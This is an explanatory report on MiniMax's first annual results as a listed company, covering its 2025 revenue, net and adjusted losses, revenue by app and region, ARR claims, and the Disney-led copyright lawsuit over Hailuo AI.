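# MiniMax's first annual results: 2025 revenue, costs and losses

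## MiniMax and its first annual results

MiniMax is a Shanghai company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) models for text, video, speech and music. It earns money through its own apps and by charging businesses and software developers to use the models directly. Its shares began trading on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange on 9 January 2026, and on 2 March it published its first full-year results as a listed company. According to MiniMax's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026), revenue was $79.0 million in 2025, up from $30.5 million in 2024, and the net loss was $1.87 billion. The widely quoted loss of about $250 million is an adjusted figure that excludes certain costs. Nearly all of the difference between the two figures is a single accounting charge, mainly on shares that the company sold to investors before the listing.

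### Founding, ownership and listing

Accounts of when MiniMax began differ because they count from different events. According to MiniMax's draft prospectus, its parent company was formed in the Cayman Islands on 30 June 2021. Yan Junjie owned 98.5% of it. Research subsidiaries in Shanghai and Beijing followed in November, and the first outside investors signed in December. Liu (2025), in *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*, dates the company from that December. MiniMax itself uses 2022. It started work that January with just over ten research staff, and in the first month it spent a little over $80,000 on research and $18,000 on administration.

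Yan is chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* lists Yan's mathematics degree from Southeast University, doctorate in AI from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and postdoctoral research at Tsinghua University. Yan previously spent more than six years at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company listed in Hong Kong, and became a vice president there. Yun Yeyi, MiniMax's president and the other founder named in the prospectus, also came from SenseTime. MiniMax had 415 full-time employees at the end of 2025 according to the annual report, but the earlier results announcement gives 428 for the same date, with the same total pay.

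Some of MiniMax's shares carry ten votes each, and most of those belong to Yan. At the time of the annual report, he had about 25% of all shares and 71% of the votes. The largest outside shareholders are the e-commerce group Alibaba and the game developer miHoYo, with roughly 12.6% and 5.1% of all shares. (Those two percentages are calculated from share counts in the annual report, which gives the two holdings only as percentages of the ordinary one-vote shares.) An executive from each company sits on MiniMax's board.

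MiniMax sold 29,197,600 new shares at HK$165 each in the January offering. This raised about HK$4.8 billion before costs, according to *MiniMax Group HK$4.8 billion IPO*, a notice from Davis Polk, the law firm that advised the company. The underwriting banks also used their option to take another 4,379,640 shares at the same price, for a calculated total of about HK$5.5 billion. MiniMax listed under Chapter 18C of the exchange's rules, a route for specialist technology companies. It acknowledged in the summary chapter of the draft prospectus that it could not meet the exchange's ordinary financial tests.

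MiniMax listed nine days after the end of its financial year, so the 2025 accounts include none of the money it raised in the listing. The investors' preferred shares still counted as debt on 31 December.

### Models, products and terms

MiniMax's first text model, abab 1, dates from April 2022 and served only the company's own products. The current line of text models began with M1 in June 2025, followed by M2 that October. A variant called M2-her runs the company's character-chat apps, and M2.5, aimed at coding and office work, followed in February 2026. The first video and music models appeared in August 2024. MiniMax gives two launch dates for its first speech model in the same chapter of the draft prospectus, December 2022 in the narrative and November 2023 in the list of milestones.

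MiniMax released its apps after its text models. It launched Talkie, an app for chatting with AI characters, abroad in June 2023, and a counterpart, Xingye, in mainland China that September. Hailuo AI, launched in August 2024, generates images and video. MiniMax Audio produces speech, and an agent app that shares the company's name carries out tasks such as research and coding. MiniMax calls these apps its AI-native products, and they brought in about two thirds of 2025 revenue. The rest came from the Open Platform, through which businesses and developers pay to use the models, and from other enterprise services such as licensing a model to run on a customer's own systems.

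MiniMax reports more than 236 million cumulative users by the end of 2025. Under the prospectus's definitions, this total adds registered accounts and activated devices, so it may count one person several times, and it still includes someone who opened an app once in 2023. The apps averaged 27.6 million monthly active users in the first nine months of 2025. That figure can also count a person more than once, but it measures current use.

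Four technical terms recur throughout the accounts. *Training* is the computation that creates or improves a model by setting its parameters, the internal numbers that hold the patterns it has picked up from data. *Inference* is the computation that runs a finished model for a user. In the example in MiniMax's *Glossary of Technical Terms*, someone types a message into the company's app, and inference generates the text of the reply.

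MiniMax's *Financial Information*, the finance chapter of the draft prospectus, counts inference under cost of sales, and training, fine-tuning (adapting an existing model to a particular task) and experiments under research and development. Gross profit therefore reflects the cost of answering users but not the cost of building the model.

A *token* is a small unit of text or other data that a model processes, often a word or part of one. An *API*, or application programming interface, is a set of rules that lets one program use another. A business can use MiniMax's models in its own software through the API, and its monthly bill depends on how many tokens it has used.

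In its results announcement, MiniMax says M2.5 can run for an hour at 100 tokens per second, or 360,000 tokens in total, for one dollar. It also says $10,000 would keep four agents (programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks) running for a year, but at a dollar an hour, those 35,040 hours would cost about $35,000. The price would have to be about 29 cents an hour to fit the $10,000 budget.

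### From revenue to net loss

The main lines of the 2024 and 2025 accounts are below. Costs and losses appear as positive amounts.

| $ million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 30.5 | 79.0 |
| Cost of sales | 26.8 | 59.0 |
| Gross profit | 3.7 | 20.1 |
| Selling and distribution expenses | 87.0 | 51.9 |
| Administrative expenses | 14.4 | 36.8 |
| Research and development expenses | 189.0 | 252.8 |
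| Fair value loss on financial liabilities | 214.2 | 1,589.9 |
| Net loss | 465.2 | 1,871.6 |
| Adjusted net loss | 244.2 | 250.9 |
| Cash balance at year end | 880.6 | 1,050.3 |

An income statement starts with revenue, what a company earned from customers in the period, and subtracts costs in stages. The first is cost of sales, the cost of delivering the service. Subtracting it left MiniMax with a gross profit of $20.1 million in 2025, or 25.4% of revenue (its gross margin).

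Operating expenses pay for running and developing the business as a whole. MiniMax reports them in three lines: selling and distribution, which includes promoting the apps; administration, which in 2025 included the cost of preparing for the listing; and research and development. MiniMax does not report their total, but they add up to $341.5 million, more than four times its revenue. The company also had $40.4 million of other income, largely gains on investment products that it buys from banks with its spare cash, and $0.7 million of finance costs and write-downs. After these items, the loss is $281.8 million, which is also a calculated figure.

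The last item, a fair value loss of $1,589.9 million, is far larger than all the others. A company records a fair value loss when a liability it carries at estimated market value rises in value. Here the liability was mainly the preferred shares. This charge brings the net loss to $1,871.6 million under IFRS, the international accounting rules that MiniMax follows. There was no income tax. The adjusted net loss of $250.9 million excludes the fair value charge, share-based pay and listing expenses.

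An income statement does not track cash. When a user pays for a membership in advance, for example, MiniMax receives the money at once but records the revenue over the membership period. Some costs, like the fair value loss, involve no payment. So the cash balance could rise by $169.7 million in a year with a net loss of $1.87 billion, mainly because investors put in new money. "Cash balance" is the company's own, fairly broad measure. At the end of 2025 it included $507.6 million of cash and cash equivalents, the narrower line on the balance sheet, and nearly all the rest was in the bank investment products.

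MiniMax had no revenue in 2022 and $3.5 million in 2023, when cost of sales exceeded revenue by $0.9 million. Revenue grew by 782% in 2024, from that small base, and by 158.9% in 2025. Although the growth rate fell sharply, MiniMax added more revenue in 2025 (about $49 million) than in 2024 (about $27 million), as calculated from the annual figures. Gross profit rose by 437.2% in 2025, also from a small base of $3.7 million.

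The smaller loss is so widely quoted probably in part because of the layout of the company's press release. MiniMax (2026) gave only the adjusted loss in the highlights and the written financial review, and left the net loss of $1,871.6 million to the tables and notes at the end. The formal announcement to the stock exchange gives both figures on the first page. Some news articles also reported both. Zhu, in *MiniMax revenue jumps 159% in first results since IPO*, gave the net loss first and then the adjusted one, and Yicai's *MiniMax’s Stock Jumps After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles* put the two side by side.

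### Audited and unaudited figures

The 2025 figures come from MiniMax's accounts, which Ernst & Young audited and the company later published in full in its annual report. The March announcement is an extract from those accounts. Ernst & Young checked that the numbers in the announcement's financial statements and notes matched the audited ones, but gave no separate assurance on the announcement.

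MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), published on 26 August, gives newer figures for January to June 2026. These are unaudited, though Ernst & Young reviewed them, which is a less thorough check than an audit. In an audit, accountants test balances and transactions against evidence and give an opinion on whether the accounts present a fair picture. In a review, they mostly question management and look for figures that seem out of line, and they report only whether they noticed anything that suggests a problem. The comparison figures for the first half of 2025 are also unaudited, so any growth rate between the two half-years is calculated from two unaudited numbers.

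The half-year results are still usable, and they are too large to set aside. Revenue was $116.6 million, up 283.1% from the same months of 2025, as The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half* also reported. MiniMax's revenue in all its previous years combined was $113.0 million, calculated from the annual accounts. A modest error in the August figures would not change the overall picture much, but it could matter for smaller items such as gross profit, which was $20.8 million.

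Several figures that MiniMax publishes alongside its accounts are unaudited for both periods. User totals and token volumes are the company's own counts. MiniMax calculates its adjusted net loss from the audited net loss, but the adjusted figure is not part of the audited statements.

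## How MiniMax earned $79 million

MiniMax's apps earned $53.1 million in 2025, up 143.4% from 2024. Its Open Platform and other enterprise services earned $26.0 million, up 197.8%. But app revenue fell from the third quarter to the fourth, while platform revenue rose by about 70%. (MiniMax does not publish these quarterly figures, but they can be calculated from its published totals.) In the first half of 2026, the platform became the larger business.

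### When a sale counts as revenue

Memberships unlock extra features in an app. According to the finance chapter of its draft prospectus, MiniMax records the fee as revenue evenly over the membership term, even though it gives no refunds. If someone buys a one-year membership for $120 on 1 October, MiniMax records about $30 of revenue by the end of December. The other $90 stays on the balance sheet as a contract liability, an obligation to provide something a customer has already paid for, and becomes revenue the following year.

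Users also buy credits in the apps and spend them on virtual items. When a user consumes an item at once, MiniMax records the revenue at that moment. It spreads revenue from items that users keep over the time it expects an average paying user to stay active. A longer estimate of that time would push revenue into later years.

MiniMax sells advertising space in Talkie/Xingye, partly through a mediation platform (a service that fills an app's ad slots from several ad networks). The company generally records the revenue when a user sees or clicks on an ad.

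MiniMax records API revenue on its Open Platform as customers use tokens. It charges a fixed price for model licences and other enterprise services, such as a dedicated pool of computing power that lets a model run at a predictable speed.

MiniMax typically records all of such a fixed fee when the customer accepts the service. A large licence accepted in December therefore counts entirely towards the fourth quarter, even if the customer uses the model for years. Neither the finance chapter nor the financial review in the annual report separates these contracts from API sales, so it is hard to tell how much they affect the quarterly figures.

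MiniMax records the commissions kept by app stores and other distributors as a cost rather than deducting them from revenue. Its customers include Alibaba, its largest outside shareholder. In *Connected Transactions*, the prospectus chapter on dealings with related parties, the directors say the fees Alibaba pays are in line with market practice.

### Talkie/Xingye and Hailuo AI

The annual report's financial review divides revenue only between apps and platform. The draft prospectus splits it by product, but only for January to September 2025, when MiniMax earned $53.4 million, about two thirds of the year's total. The user numbers below come from the summary chapter.

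| January–September 2025 | Average monthly active users | Paying users | Revenue, $ million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Talkie/Xingye | 20,051,000 | 1,390,400 | 18.8 |
| Hailuo AI | 5,648,000 | 311,100 | 17.5 |
| MiniMax Audio | 494,000 | 59,800 | 1.1 |
| MiniMax (the agent app) | 1,429,000 | 10,300 | 0.8 |
| Open Platform and enterprise services | 16,000 | 2,500 | 15.4 |

Talkie/Xingye had more than three times as many monthly users as Hailuo AI but earned only slightly more, $18.8 million compared with $17.5 million. Most Talkie/Xingye users pay nothing, and the app earned $11.2 million from advertising, $6.6 million from memberships and $1.0 million from credits. Hailuo AI had no advertising revenue. It earned $14.1 million from memberships and the rest from credits. Membership and credit revenue over the nine months works out to about $56 per paying user for Hailuo AI and about $5.40 for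 Talkie/Xingye.

MiniMax counts anyone who made at least one purchase during the period as a paying user, so someone who bought a few credits in January counts the same as a member who renewed every month. Dividing the apps' paying users by their monthly users gives 6.4%, but the share who pay in any one month is almost certainly lower, because the count of paying users builds up over nine months, while the count of monthly users is a monthly average.

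Hailuo AI earned $17.5 million in the first three quarters of 2025, an average of $5.8 million a quarter. That quarterly average was about two and a half times the $2.3 million the app earned in the last quarter of 2024, the first in which MiniMax recorded revenue from it. Hailuo AI accounted for 71% of the increase in app revenue between the first nine months of 2024 and the same period of 2025.

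MiniMax says in its annual report that app revenue rose because users were more engaged and more willing to pay. The number of paying app users rose to 1,771,600 in the first nine months of 2025, from 489,100 a year earlier, and their average spending roughly doubled, from about $7 to $15. The increase in average spending came entirely from the newer apps, chiefly Hailuo AI. Talkie/Xingye gained users, but average spending among its paying users fell from about $7.40 to $5.40, and its advertising revenue per monthly user fell from about 80 cents to 56 cents over the nine months. All these averages are calculated.

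The mix of payments changed greatly as a result. The table groups the prospectus figures by payment method, with calculated totals for memberships and credits.

| $ million | Jan–Sep 2024 | Share of revenue | Jan–Sep 2025 | Share of revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Memberships | 2.9 | 15.0% | 22.2 | 41.5% |
| Credits | 0.7 | 3.7% | 4.7 | 8.7% |
| Advertising | 9.9 | 50.9% | 11.2 | 20.9% |
| Open Platform and enterprise services | 5.9 | 30.5% | 15.4 | 28.9% |
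| Total | 19.5 | 100% | 53.4 | 100% |

In early 2024 MiniMax earned half its revenue by showing advertisements to people chatting with AI characters. A year later memberships were the largest source, and advertising had shrunk to about a fifth of the total. Advertising revenue also fell in dollar terms, from $4.7 million in the last quarter of 2024 to an average of $3.7 million a quarter from January to September 2025, as calculated from the same tables.

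### Customers of the Open Platform

By the end of September 2025, about 132,000 customers had made at least one API call on the Open Platform, and about 16,000 did so in an average month. MiniMax counts customers on the platform as paying if they used at least $50 worth of API calls during the nine months, which averages less than $6 a month. Only about 2,500 customers, fewer than 2% of the 132,000, reached that threshold.

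MiniMax counts each account as a customer. It asks for little more than an email address, a phone number and a nickname at sign-up, and says in the prospectus summary that it cannot reliably tell a company from an individual developer. Its announced totals for "enterprise customers and developers" therefore include people who tried the API once and never came back.

The number of paying customers rose from about 400 to 2,500 between the first nine months of 2024 and the same period of 2025. Platform revenue rose more slowly, by 160%, so revenue per paying customer fell from roughly $15,000 to $6,000. These calculated averages are somewhat too high because the revenue includes licences and other fixed-price contracts, but MiniMax confirms that the average fell. The company calls this a positive sign, saying that smaller customers had joined the big early ones and made it less dependent on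 a few accounts. The figures fit that explanation, but the averages alone cannot rule out that some early customers cut their spending.

### Revenue by quarter

MiniMax publishes its results twice a year, so quarterly revenue has to be calculated by subtraction. Revenue was $30.4 million from January to June 2025, according to the comparison figures in the interim results, and $53.4 million from January to September, according to the prospectus. The difference, $23.0 million, is third-quarter revenue. Subtracting the nine-month figure from the full year's $79.0 million gives $25.6 million for the fourth quarter. The same method works for each business and for the last quarter of 2024. For the half-years, the table shows average revenue per quarter.

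| $ million per quarter (calculated) | Apps | Open Platform and enterprise | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| October–December 2024 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 11.1 |
| January–June 2025, average | 10.6 | 4.6 | 15.2 |
| July–September 2025 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 23.0 |
| October–December 2025 | 15.1 | 10.5 | 25.6 |
| January–June 2026, average | 21.3 | 37.0 | 58.3 |

Revenue grew 158.9% in 2025, but growth slowed at the end of the year. Revenue in the first nine months was 174.7% higher than a year earlier. Fourth-quarter revenue was 131% higher than a year earlier and only 11% higher than in the third quarter. Between the third and fourth quarters, platform revenue rose by $4.3 million while app revenue fell by $1.7 million.

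Year-on-year growth in app revenue fell from 181% in the first nine months to 82% in the fourth quarter, while growth in platform revenue rose from 160% to 278%. The consumer apps brought in 67% of revenue for the full year and the enterprise platform 33%, but the platform's share was 41% in the fourth quarter.

The management discussion in MiniMax's annual report covers only the full year and does not explain the fall in app revenue. One possible cause is weaker advertising income from Talkie/Xingye, which had already declined earlier in the year. Another is lower spending on Hailuo AI. In October MiniMax released a new video model, Hailuo 2.3, with a "Fast" version that could cut the cost of making videos in batches by up to half, and customers who need fewer credits per video may spend less. The filings do not directly support either explanation.

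A cut in marketing is a less likely cause of the fall in app revenue. Selling expenses, calculated by the same subtraction, rose from about $6.5 million in the third quarter to $12.6 million in the fourth.

The fall could also partly result from calculating the fourth quarter by subtracting the nine-month figures from the full-year figures. If MiniMax corrected any nine-month figures at the end of the year, the whole correction would appear in the fourth quarter. Moving some sales from one business to the other would similarly distort the result. There is no sign of either change, as the split of 2024 revenue is the same in the prospectus and the annual report. The fourth-quarter figures are also more reliable than those for the third quarter, which depend on the unaudited total for the first half of 2025.

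### The platform overtakes the apps

The platform brought in $73.9 million in the first half of 2026, up from $9.2 million a year earlier. That was 63.4% of MiniMax's total revenue of $116.6 million. Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026) reported that the platform had replaced the apps as the company's main source of revenue. The platform had been the main source once before, in 2023, when it brought in 78% of the company's $3.5 million.

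App revenue doubled year on year to $42.6 million. It averaged $21.3 million a quarter, 42% above the last quarter of 2025, so the fall at the end of that year did not continue. MiniMax attributes the growth to user engagement, willingness to pay and Hailuo AI, in almost the same words as in its annual report.

Growth was still speeding up during the half-year. According to Caijing's *MiniMax 8 月 ARR 超 8 亿美元，B 端收入占比已升至 80%* (2026), an account of the results call on 26 August, second-quarter revenue was 81.8% higher than first-quarter revenue. Given the half-year total, MiniMax earned about $41.4 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $75.2 million in the second, nearly as much as in all of 2025.

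#### New models and coding subscriptions

MiniMax attributes its sales mainly to steady improvement in its models, and the timing gives this some support. Its text model M2, released in October 2025, became the first Chinese model to pass 50 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Platform revenue rose by 70% that quarter.

M2.5 followed in February 2026. That month, customers used more than six times as many tokens a day on the M2 series as in December. Use through the Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers, grew more than tenfold. Total revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 62% higher than in the fourth quarter of 2025, by calculation. Token use grew much faster than revenue, but the two are not directly comparable because the token figures cover only text models, while revenue also includes video, speech and all the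 apps.

M3, the next main text model, probably had little effect on the half-year figures. MiniMax released it before the end of June, and Caixin ran a headline on 1 June about the price of a new MiniMax model, presumably M3. If M3 launched around then, it was on sale for only about the last month of the half-year, and most of the second-quarter jump would have come from the M2 series and new ways of selling it.

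One of these is the Token Plan, a subscription that gives customers an allowance of model use. MiniMax attributes the platform's growth partly to the plan's rapid adoption, along with more paying users and more API calls, but does not say how much revenue the plan brought in. The company also credits "paying individual users" for the rise in platform revenue, so some subscribers may be individuals, and not all of the platform's growth came from companies.

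It is also unclear when MiniMax records a Token Plan payment as revenue. The revenue policy in the draft prospectus covers app memberships and API calls billed by use, but has no separate rule for a prepaid plan on the platform. MiniMax might spread the fee over the plan's term or record it as customers use their tokens.

The use of agents, as well as better models, may have contributed to the growth. Caijing reported that MiniMax said on the August call that an agent turns one instruction from a person into many requests to a model, and may start further agents that send their own requests. Token use can therefore rise much faster than the number of users. Agents also increase demand for other companies' models, so MiniMax might have sold far more tokens even if its models had only kept pace with the competition. The timing of its releases is not enough to separate the effect of better models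 from that of agents.

Caijing reported that M3 was better than the M2 series and cost the same, but Caixin's headline of 1 June described a steep price rise for the new model. Both could be right if MiniMax raised the list price and then offered a discount, but neither article gives the prices needed to check.

Customer numbers rose along with revenue. MiniMax had served 214,000 enterprise customers and developers by the end of 2025. The total had passed 1 million by late May 2026, according to Jiemian's *MiniMax says enterprise client base has grown fivefold in six months* (2026), and 2 million by the August call. If MiniMax still counts every account that has ever made an API call, these totals measure how many people have tried the platform. The number spending at least $50 would be a better guide to sales.

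### Annual recurring revenue

Besides its twice-yearly accounts, MiniMax reports annual recurring revenue (ARR), which projects current recurring sales over a full year. An ARR of $800 million means that recurring sales are running at about $66.7 million a month, not that the company has earned or will earn $800 million. In the Yicai article *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人*, Liu (2026) cautioned that ARR is not the same as revenue in the accounts.

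MiniMax executives said on the March results call that ARR had passed $150 million in February (KrASIA, 2026). In late May the company said that ARR had more than doubled in two months, but didn't give an amount. In August Yan Junjie put ARR at over $800 million.

None of the press accounts of these announcements explains how MiniMax calculates ARR. The method matters because, while monthly membership fees are clearly recurring revenue, API customers pay no fixed monthly fee and can stop at any time. Multiplying one busy month of API sales by twelve would be accurate only if sales stayed that high all year.

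As a rough check on the ARR figures, the table compares them with each quarter's reported revenue multiplied by four. It includes two estimates from *MiniMax*, a profile by Sacra, which researches technology businesses.

| Period | Quarterly revenue × 4, $ million (calculated) | ARR, $ million |
|---|---:|---|
| October–December 2025 | 102 | 100 at year end (Sacra's estimate) |
| January–March 2026 | 165 | over 150 in February (MiniMax) |
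| April–June 2026 | 301 | 400 in April (Sacra's estimate) |
| August 2026 | not yet reported | over 800 (MiniMax) |

The February figure agrees well with the accounts, but Sacra's estimate for April looks too high. Sales at an annual rate of $400 million would have brought in $100 million over a quarter, even with no further growth, but MiniMax recorded about $75 million.

The August figure is 2.7 times the annualised revenue of the second quarter, which is possible at the growth rate MiniMax reported in May. If ARR was $170 million at the end of March and doubled every two months, revenue for April to June would have been about $75 million, which matches the accounts, and ARR would have reached $800 million around the middle of August. The $170 million starting point is an assumption that happens to fit, so the calculation does not confirm the August figure and shows only that MiniMax's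 statements are consistent with one another and with its reported revenue.

Nearly all of the acceleration would have to come from the platform. Liu reported Yan as saying that businesses and developers made up about 80% of ARR in August and consumers about 20%, compared with 30% and 70% a year earlier. At $800 million in ARR, the August shares are about $640 million from businesses and developers and $160 million from consumers. Doubling revenue from the first half of 2026 to cover a year gives $148 million for the platform and $85 million for the apps. By these calculations, consumer sales had almost doubled from their first-half average, and business sales had more than quadrupled.

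Token use grew faster than ARR. Customers used 20 times as many tokens in July as in January, according to Caijing, while total ARR rose a little more than fivefold between February and August. Platform sales alone are a fairer comparison. If the platform made up 41% of ARR in February, as it did of revenue in the previous quarter, its ARR grew about tenfold, and MiniMax would have been earning about half as much per token in the summer as at the start of the year. This estimate is rough because the months do not match exactly and the apps use tokens too. A lower average price would not necessarily be bad for the company, because its margin also depends on the cost of running the models.

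The August figure appears to be the latest ARR MiniMax has disclosed. Leiphone's *国产大模型企业半月「连签三单」，中国 AI 出海正在加速* reported three new partnerships abroad in September, but a partnership adds nothing to revenue until customers start paying. The accounts for the second half of 2026, due by the end of March 2027, will show how much revenue MiniMax earned. If sales stayed at the August level from September to December, those four months would bring in about $267 million, more than twice the revenue of the first half.

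## Sales outside mainland China

MiniMax earned $57.7 million of its 2025 revenue, or 73.0%, outside mainland China and $21.4 million inside it, according to the annual report's financial review. The outside share was 69.8% in 2024. By calculation, revenue grew 171% outside the mainland and 132% inside. Yicai described the 73% as sales abroad, but MiniMax counts customers in Hong Kong as outside the mainland.

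The annual report's review divides sales into only these two geographic categories. The finance chapter of MiniMax's draft prospectus also gives figures for Singapore and the United States, up to September 2025.

| $ million | 2023 | 2024 | Jan–Sep 2024 | Jan–Sep 2025 | Share, Jan–Sep 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mainland China | 2.8 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 26.9% |
| Singapore | 0.0 | 11.5 | 7.7 | 13.0 | 24.3% |
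| United States | 0.6 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 10.9 | 20.4% |
| Others | 0.1 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 15.1 | 28.4% |
| Total | 3.5 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 53.4 | 100% |

"Others" covers 221 countries and territories. Europe, the Middle East and Africa accounted for $8.1 million of the revenue in this category. By calculation, the rest of Asia-Pacific contributed $5.3 million and the Americas outside the United States contributed $1.7 million.

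MiniMax earned 80.8% of its small 2023 revenue in mainland China. Revenue from Singapore overtook mainland revenue in 2024, but most of the growth in 2025 came from elsewhere. Between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, US revenue nearly quadrupled and revenue from "others" rose sevenfold, adding a combined $21.0 million. App memberships and credits added $23.2 million over the same period, mostly from Hailuo AI, so app subscribers in many countries probably account for much of the increase. The finance chapter doesn't show each product's revenue by country, which would be needed to confirm this.

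### How MiniMax assigns a sale to a country

MiniMax assigns app sales to a country by the user's billing address, and Open Platform sales by where the customer is incorporated. If a Shanghai software company buys API access through a Singapore subsidiary, the sale therefore counts towards Singapore, even if all the engineers using the model are in Shanghai.

This method has some gaps. For example, individual developers have no place of incorporation, and sales through a reseller may be counted where the reseller is incorporated rather than where the final users are.

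The largest gap is advertising, for which MiniMax gives no separate rule in the finance chapter. Someone who watches an advertisement in Talkie may never have entered a billing address, because the money comes from an advertiser or an intermediary. If MiniMax uses the payer's address, an advertisement seen in Brazil could count as a sale in Singapore.

### Singapore's large share

Singapore has about six million residents, so its share of revenue is hard to explain by local users alone. Revenue there in the first nine months of 2025 was more than $2 per resident, compared with about three cents in the United States. Paying app users spent an average of about $15 each in that period. At that rate, Singapore's $13.0 million would have required roughly 860,000 paying users, or one resident in seven and nearly half of the apps' paying users worldwide.

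Talkie/Xingye's advertising revenue is a better match, at least in 2024.

| $ million | Singapore revenue | Advertising revenue | Singapore ÷ advertising (calculated) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| January–September 2024 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 77% |
| October–December 2024 (calculated) | 3.8 | 4.7 | 81% |
| January–September 2025 | 13.0 | 11.2 | 116% |

Revenue from Singapore was about $1,000 in 2023, when Talkie was already available abroad but carried no paid advertising. In 2024, when advertising revenue began, Singapore became the largest market, with revenue equal to about four fifths of advertising revenue. The most likely explanation is that intermediaries registered in Singapore paid for most of the advertising. This is inferred from the timing and amounts, and MiniMax does not confirm it in the finance chapter.

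At least $1.8 million of Singapore's revenue in 2025 came from sources other than advertising, even if all advertising revenue came through Singapore. If the 2024 ratio still held, the amount would be about $4 million. Some of that probably came from platform customers incorporated in Singapore, where many Chinese and Western companies have regional subsidiaries.

MiniMax's corporate structure is a less likely explanation for Singapore's share of revenue. Customers who buy Hailuo AI subscriptions on its website pay Nanonoble, a Singapore company, according to Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025). But MiniMax assigns revenue by the customer's location, not by which of its companies receives the money. Singapore also brought in 39.4% of revenue in the first nine months of 2024, before Hailuo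 AI had earned anything.

If intermediaries in Singapore also paid for advertisements shown to Xingye's users in mainland China, the 73% would overstate the share of revenue MiniMax earns from foreign users. The effect would be limited, though, because even without Singapore, 64% of the remaining revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from outside the mainland.

### Why a Chinese AI company sells abroad

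MiniMax built products for foreign users early on, launching Talkie abroad three months before Xingye came out in mainland China. In its annual report, the company credits its international growth to launching products in several markets at once.

MiniMax also attributes the growth of its apps to users' greater willingness to pay, but does not compare mainland users with others. The revenue figures fit the common view that consumers in richer countries pay more readily for software, but they don't prove it, because calculating average spending by country would require user numbers for each country.

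Competition at home is another likely reason. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all offer free AI apps in China and can fund them with profits from other businesses, which makes it harder for a start-up that depends on memberships to charge for something similar. Competition abroad is also strong, but the leading US companies charge for their best models, which leaves room for a cheaper alternative.

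MiniMax can sell abroad without a large sales force because developers anywhere can sign up for its API online or find its models through a service such as OpenRouter. The company had roughly 400 employees, far too few to staff offices in most of the places where it has customers. Its text model M2 also topped the global trending list on Hugging Face, a US site where developers share models.

Publishing a model's weights (the parameters it learned in training) can help with this kind of distribution, because developers can try the model on their own machines. MiniMax published the weights of its video model H3 shortly after June 2026 and expects this to give businesses more ways to use it. But some of those businesses may run the model themselves and pay MiniMax nothing.

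### Faster growth at home in 2026

Revenue outside mainland China rose from $21.9 million in the first half of 2025 to $70.8 million in the first half of 2026. Mainland revenue grew faster, from $8.6 million to $45.7 million, so the share from outside the mainland fell from 71.8% to 60.8%. Customers outside the mainland accounted for 57% of the total increase, calculated from these figures.

The mainland's share of revenue was 25% in the third quarter of 2025 and 27% in the fourth, calculated by subtracting the published totals, as for the quarterly figures above. Mainland revenue then jumped from $7.0 million in the fourth quarter to an average of $22.9 million a quarter in the first half of 2026.

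MiniMax does not explain the jump in its interim results, but the Open Platform must have contributed. App revenue rose by $21.4 million worldwide, while mainland revenue rose by $37.2 million. Even if all the growth in app revenue had come from the mainland, the platform would still account for the other $15.8 million.

The platform also relied heavily on mainland customers in 2023. The apps earned only $0.8 million in total that year, so at least $2.0 million of the mainland's $2.8 million, or at least three quarters of the platform's revenue, came from the platform's mainland customers. If the platform's customers were still more concentrated in the mainland than app users, its growth from 30% to 63% of total revenue would have raised the mainland's share, even if the geographic mix of each business's customers stayed the same.

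Platform sales outside the mainland were probably growing even faster. Mainland revenue from all products equaled 93% of the platform's worldwide revenue in the first half of 2025 and 62% a year later. Unless mainland app revenue fell, the platform's revenue outside the mainland must have risen by at least $27.5 million. The falling share of revenue from outside the mainland therefore does not mean foreign businesses lost interest in MiniMax's models.

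It is less clear why mainland businesses and developers bought so much more. The spread of agents and the launch of the Token Plan may both have contributed, but MiniMax does not give sales of either by location. A few large licences could also explain the increase. Growth from licences would be less likely to last than growth from regular API use.

### The Hollywood lawsuit over Hailuo AI

The largest known legal risk abroad concerns Hailuo AI, the app that drove most of the growth in consumer revenue. On 16 September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in a federal court in California. They allege that MiniMax copied their works without permission to develop Hailuo AI, and that the service produces images and videos of their characters on request, including Darth Vader, Wonder Woman and the Minions. They also accuse MiniMax of using such characters in advertising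 that called Hailuo AI a "Hollywood studio in your pocket".

The studios argue that MiniMax could easily prevent this, because it already blocks some violent and nude images. A similar filter could block many of the outputs, probably at modest cost. The claim about training may be more serious, because a filter would not undo any copying MiniMax did while building the model.

On 22 May 2026 the judge refused MiniMax's request to dismiss Disney's copyright suit. Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) names the defendants as Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology, which does business as MiniMax, and Nanonoble. They had argued, among other things, that US courts had no authority over them. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), the court found that their application to register the MiniMax trademark in the United States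 was enough to establish jurisdiction. Companies that apply to register trademarks in the United States may therefore find it harder to stay out of its courts.

The court also held that distinctive characters can have copyright protection separate from that of the films in which they appear. It accepted that the studios had plausibly alleged infringement in both training and outputs. Loeb & Loeb add that the advertising was enough to support a claim that MiniMax had encouraged its users to infringe. MiniMax has not lost the case, because at this stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal violation.

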